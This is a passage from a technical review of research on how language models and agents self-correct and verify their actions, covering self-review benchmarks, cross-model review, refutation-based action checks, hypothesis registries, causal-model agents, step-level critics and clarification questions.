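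Self-review is the easiest of these methods to set up, but early results were discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), models solved a problem, criticised their solution and answered again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Earlier studies had found improvements, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which kept it from changing an answer that was already right.

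The same paper tested whether having copies of a model criticize each other justified the extra computation. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds produced nine responses per problem and reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote among nine separate responses reached 88.2%. Criticism should therefore get credit for a gain only if the method beats a majority vote among the same number of responses.

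Later work suggests that models often have the ability to correct an error but don't use it on their own text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The gap between the two is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

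A model that recovered from 80% of the errors in a user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply would have a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models not trained to reason was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Ordinary examples of good answers contain almost no corrections, while examples written by reasoning models contain many. Further training on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. The difference in training data may also help explain why earlier errors had so little effect on models that reason first.

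Planted errors make the problem look easier to fix than it is. When Tsui showed models their own errors as if someone else had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%, possibly because they lacked the knowledge to recognise the rest. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) also found that models not trained to reason could recover from errors, but the researchers had inserted those errors too.

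Self-correction now works on some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models and found significant gains on every benchmark when they pooled the results. The largest gains were on a logic puzzle in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that every condition holds. Solutions to this puzzle are hard to find but easy to check. Mistral Large's score rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, and no model changed a correct solution to a wrong one in more than 2.1% of cases.

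When answers were harder to check, self-correction could spoil about as many as it fixed. On one set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Gemini Pro, the strongest model Stav and colleagues tested, gained only a little on most tasks. They did not compare self-correction with a majority vote, so extra attempts may explain part of the improvement.

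A different reviewer can be more selective about which solutions it rejects. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and several models then reviewed the same solutions. After a rejection, Flash-Lite could revise its answer once.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Final accuracy | Tokens per problem |
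|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52% | 668 |
| Flash-Lite itself | 85% | 35% | 58% | 2,207 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 2% | 64% | 3,511 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 0% | 52% | 1,353 |

Flash-Lite caught the most errors in its own work but also rejected 18 of its 52 correct answers. These rejections did little damage only because the model kept 15 of the 18 answers anyway. It changed the other three, and all three became wrong.

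The 12-point gain from review by gpt-oss-20b was statistically significant, but the 6-point gain from self-review was not, and neither was the difference between the two. Both kinds of review used roughly 25,000 tokens per additional correct answer. Review by Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems itself, doubled token use and changed no answers. With one reviewer of each kind, the experiment can't show whether gpt-oss-20b did well because it came from a different model family or because it was a better judge.

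In a fresh session, a model can review its work without seeing the conversation that produced it, much as removing earlier replies did in piecemeal conversations. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, documents and scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. A review in a fresh session did better than a second review in the original session, but not clearly better than a single review there. The evidence is weak because the records don't include the model's raw output, and Song excluded one set of results after finding that its source could not be confirmed.

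### Looking for evidence against an action

In self-review, a model usually rereads the same text, but an agent can also collect evidence. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) argues that what the agent looks for matters. Suppose a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the guests. The agent can confirm the amount and find everyone on the invitation, yet still charge someone who cancelled by message, even though every check it made came back positive.

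Their method, BLACKSWAN, intervenes before any action that would change something, such as sending a payment:

1. The agent states what the action should achieve.
2. It lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong, such as "a guest may have cancelled".
3. It tests each suspicion by reading existing results or collecting new ones, without changing anything.
4. If the evidence confirms any suspicion, the agent drops the action and drafts another. Otherwise it goes ahead.

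If the agent can neither confirm nor dismiss a suspicion, the suspicion does not block the action. This avoids the mistake of the presupposition checkers, which treated missing proof as a reason to reject.

Oh and colleagues tested BLACKSWAN on AppWorld, in which agents carry out everyday requests across nine simulated apps. Using Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning switched on, an ordinary agent completed 58.4% of the harder tasks and BLACKSWAN completed 84.7%. The best rival method was ACCORD, which looks for evidence that an action's requirements hold; its developers reported 69.8%. With reasoning switched off, BLACKSWAN still reached 81.5%, so what the agent looked up seems to have mattered more than how long it reasoned.

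A further comparison varied two parts of the method separately. The figures are the percentage of harder tasks completed with reasoning off.

| | Agent fixes its list before testing | Agent forms its concerns while testing |
|---|---|---|
| Asks how the action could be wrong | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| Asks what must hold for the action to be right | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for refutation helped only when the agent had to commit to a list of concerns before testing any of them. Oh and colleagues suggest that an agent that raises and tests concerns together tends to raise the ones it expects to resolve easily. Telling an agent to be sceptical may therefore achieve little if it can still choose its concerns as it goes.

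BLACKSWAN also checked the app containing the fault more often. In 53.1% of the tasks ACCORD failed, none of its checks had read anything from that app, compared with 11.3% of the tasks BLACKSWAN failed. This supports the idea that agents don't habitually look for evidence that they are wrong, and it suggests that a scaffold can make them do so.

In BLACKSWAN, the same model proposes the action, generates the suspicions and interprets the evidence, with its earlier text in view, so it may never question a premise it treats as obvious. Presenting the list of suspicions as a message from the user may reduce this problem, because models correct errors more readily when the errors seem to come from someone else. That format could also make the agent too ready to agree that something is wrong, and the agent did reject 54.4% of the actions it checked.

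On three of the four models tested, BLACKSWAN completed 1.39 to 2.25 times as many tasks as the ordinary agent, at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost. On the fourth, GLM-5.3-Flash, the ordinary agent already completed 77.5% of the harder tasks, and BLACKSWAN completed 83.5%. The method can't resolve an ambiguous instruction, because no fact in the environment refutes either reading. The agent may then keep raising the same doubt, which adds to the cost.

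### Keeping a record of rival hypotheses

BLACKSWAN tests one action at a time, but a mistaken diagnosis can affect a whole run. Two 2026 systems for scientific agents make hypotheses explicit so that the agents can revise them based on evidence.

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) proposes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. An agent enters each hypothesis in a registry with a probability, and can change that probability only by attaching evidence. The registry allows a hypothesis to be marked as supported only if its probability is at least 0.8, and as refuted only if it is at most 0.2. It never deletes an entry, so a reader can trace how the agent reached its conclusion.

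In one run, the agent lowered a hypothesis's probability from 0.35 to 0.16 after attaching a piece of evidence. By Bayes' rule, it treated the evidence as about 2.8 times as likely if the hypothesis was false as if it was true. The agent chooses the new probability and the registry doesn't check it, but a reader can ask whether 2.8 is reasonable.

Takahara and Mizoguchi gave GPT-5.5 open questions about which crystal structures a simulation favours, and ran it three times with the protocol and three times as an ordinary planning agent. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on belief updates. With the protocol, the agent updated its beliefs after 78% of the steps in which it recorded evidence.

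That comparison shows that the protocol makes updates visible, but not that it makes conclusions more accurate. The planning agent had no registry in which to record its beliefs, so it may have revised them without writing that down. The agent also judges its own evidence. Every hypothesis that began above 0.7 ended up supported, perhaps because these were good hypotheses, or perhaps because the agent was lenient when testing hypotheses it already favoured. And the registry does not control what the agent does next, so an agent could record that it had refuted the isopropyl ester and still submit it.

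*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) also measured accuracy. The system keeps several structural causal models, each a diagram of what causes what with an equation for every effect. Each model predicts the results of possible experiments, and the agent chooses one on which the predictions differ most. After running it, the agent revises the models whose predictions were wrong and discards any revision that contradicts earlier results.

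They tested EvoSCM on simulated worlds with unfamiliar physical laws. The table shows how well agents running on GPT-5.5 explained those laws.

| Version | Explanation score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 51.6% |
| EvoSCM with six rival models | 75.1% |
| EvoSCM with four rival models | 74.9% |
| EvoSCM with one model | 63.3% |
| Hypotheses written as ordinary text | 48.2% |
| Experiments chosen at random | 47.5% |

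EvoSCM also needed fewer rounds of experiments than the ordinary agent (1,685 versus 2,206). Keeping rival hypotheses improved the score by about 12 points, and choosing experiments to distinguish between them improved it even more. A version that wrote hypotheses as ordinary text did no better than the ordinary agent. This is a reason for caution about the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, although it differs from EvoSCM in many other ways.

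Comparing rival models helps an agent catch errors only where the models disagree. If all six models leave out the same cause, an experiment chosen to separate them is unlikely to reveal it. The simulated worlds also made experiments easy to run and hypotheses easy to express as equations. An agent fixing a website could still use the same idea by writing down two possible causes of the fault and running a command whose result would distinguish them.

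### Checks at every step

Developers could also check every step of a run. Sinha, Das and colleagues propose a gate for each stage in *Beyond Fluency* (2026). One gate would test whether the available tools can achieve a planned goal, another would judge each step of reasoning, and a third would try an action in a simulation before the agent performs it. The paper argues for this design but does not measure how well it works. Aggarwal's fine-tuned model gives some support for the first gate, since it learned to decline questions it had no way to answer.

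Frequent checks need a very low false alarm rate. A gate that wrongly stops 2% of sound steps will interrupt a faultless 50-step run at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found that interruptions can do serious damage. They trained a small model as a critic to predict during a run whether the agent would fail. Given one example from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic rated the failing one riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the scaffold either undid the agent's last action or added a warning, up to three times per run.

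Even an accurate critic can greatly reduce an agent's success, though the effect varies by agent. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, the critic lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64.0% to 38.5% and left GLM-4.7's unchanged at 70.3%, using the most favourable settings for each agent.

The outcome depends on how agents respond. Let p be the share of runs that would fail without the critic, r the share of those that it rescues, and h the share of successful runs that it ruins. Then

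change in success rate = p · r − (1 − p) · h

and the critic helps only when p > h/(r + h). In a pilot on simulated household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, and the critic rescued 12% of failing runs but ruined 56% of successful ones. The threshold was 0.56/0.68, or about 82%, so the critic helped, but only because there were so few successful runs to ruin. On the full set of tasks, the best version raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring these three rates on about 50 tasks before deploying a critic.

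They also estimate that predicting failures perfectly would have gained only 4 to 8 points. One likely reason is that neither the retry nor the warning told the agent what was wrong, so a retry could repeat the mistake and a warning could make the agent abandon a sound plan. BLACKSWAN also often stopped its agents, but it gave them the evidence against the action.

### Asking the user

Agents can't check some premises in their environment. If a user asks for a quarterly report, the agent may have no tool that shows whether they mean calendar quarters or the company's fiscal quarters. Asking takes the agent little effort but interrupts the user, and the question has to come early to be much use.

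Agents often ask for clarification late or not at all. Gulati and colleagues gave three models a tool for asking questions in 300 sessions where the instructions lacked something. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These models are no longer current, but the timing is poor when the goal is unclear, because in the short tasks clarifying the goal lost most of its value within the first third of a run.

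GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but completed only 3% of its sessions, compared with 11% for Claude. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that the extra questions lowered GPT-5.2's completion rate.

Asking the user also helps only if the user knows the answer. Someone who reports a login bug "that appeared after Tuesday's update" can tell an agent which login page they mean. But if the agent asks whether the bug began on Tuesday, the user will probably just repeat the claim, while the error log could show that the bug was already there on Monday.
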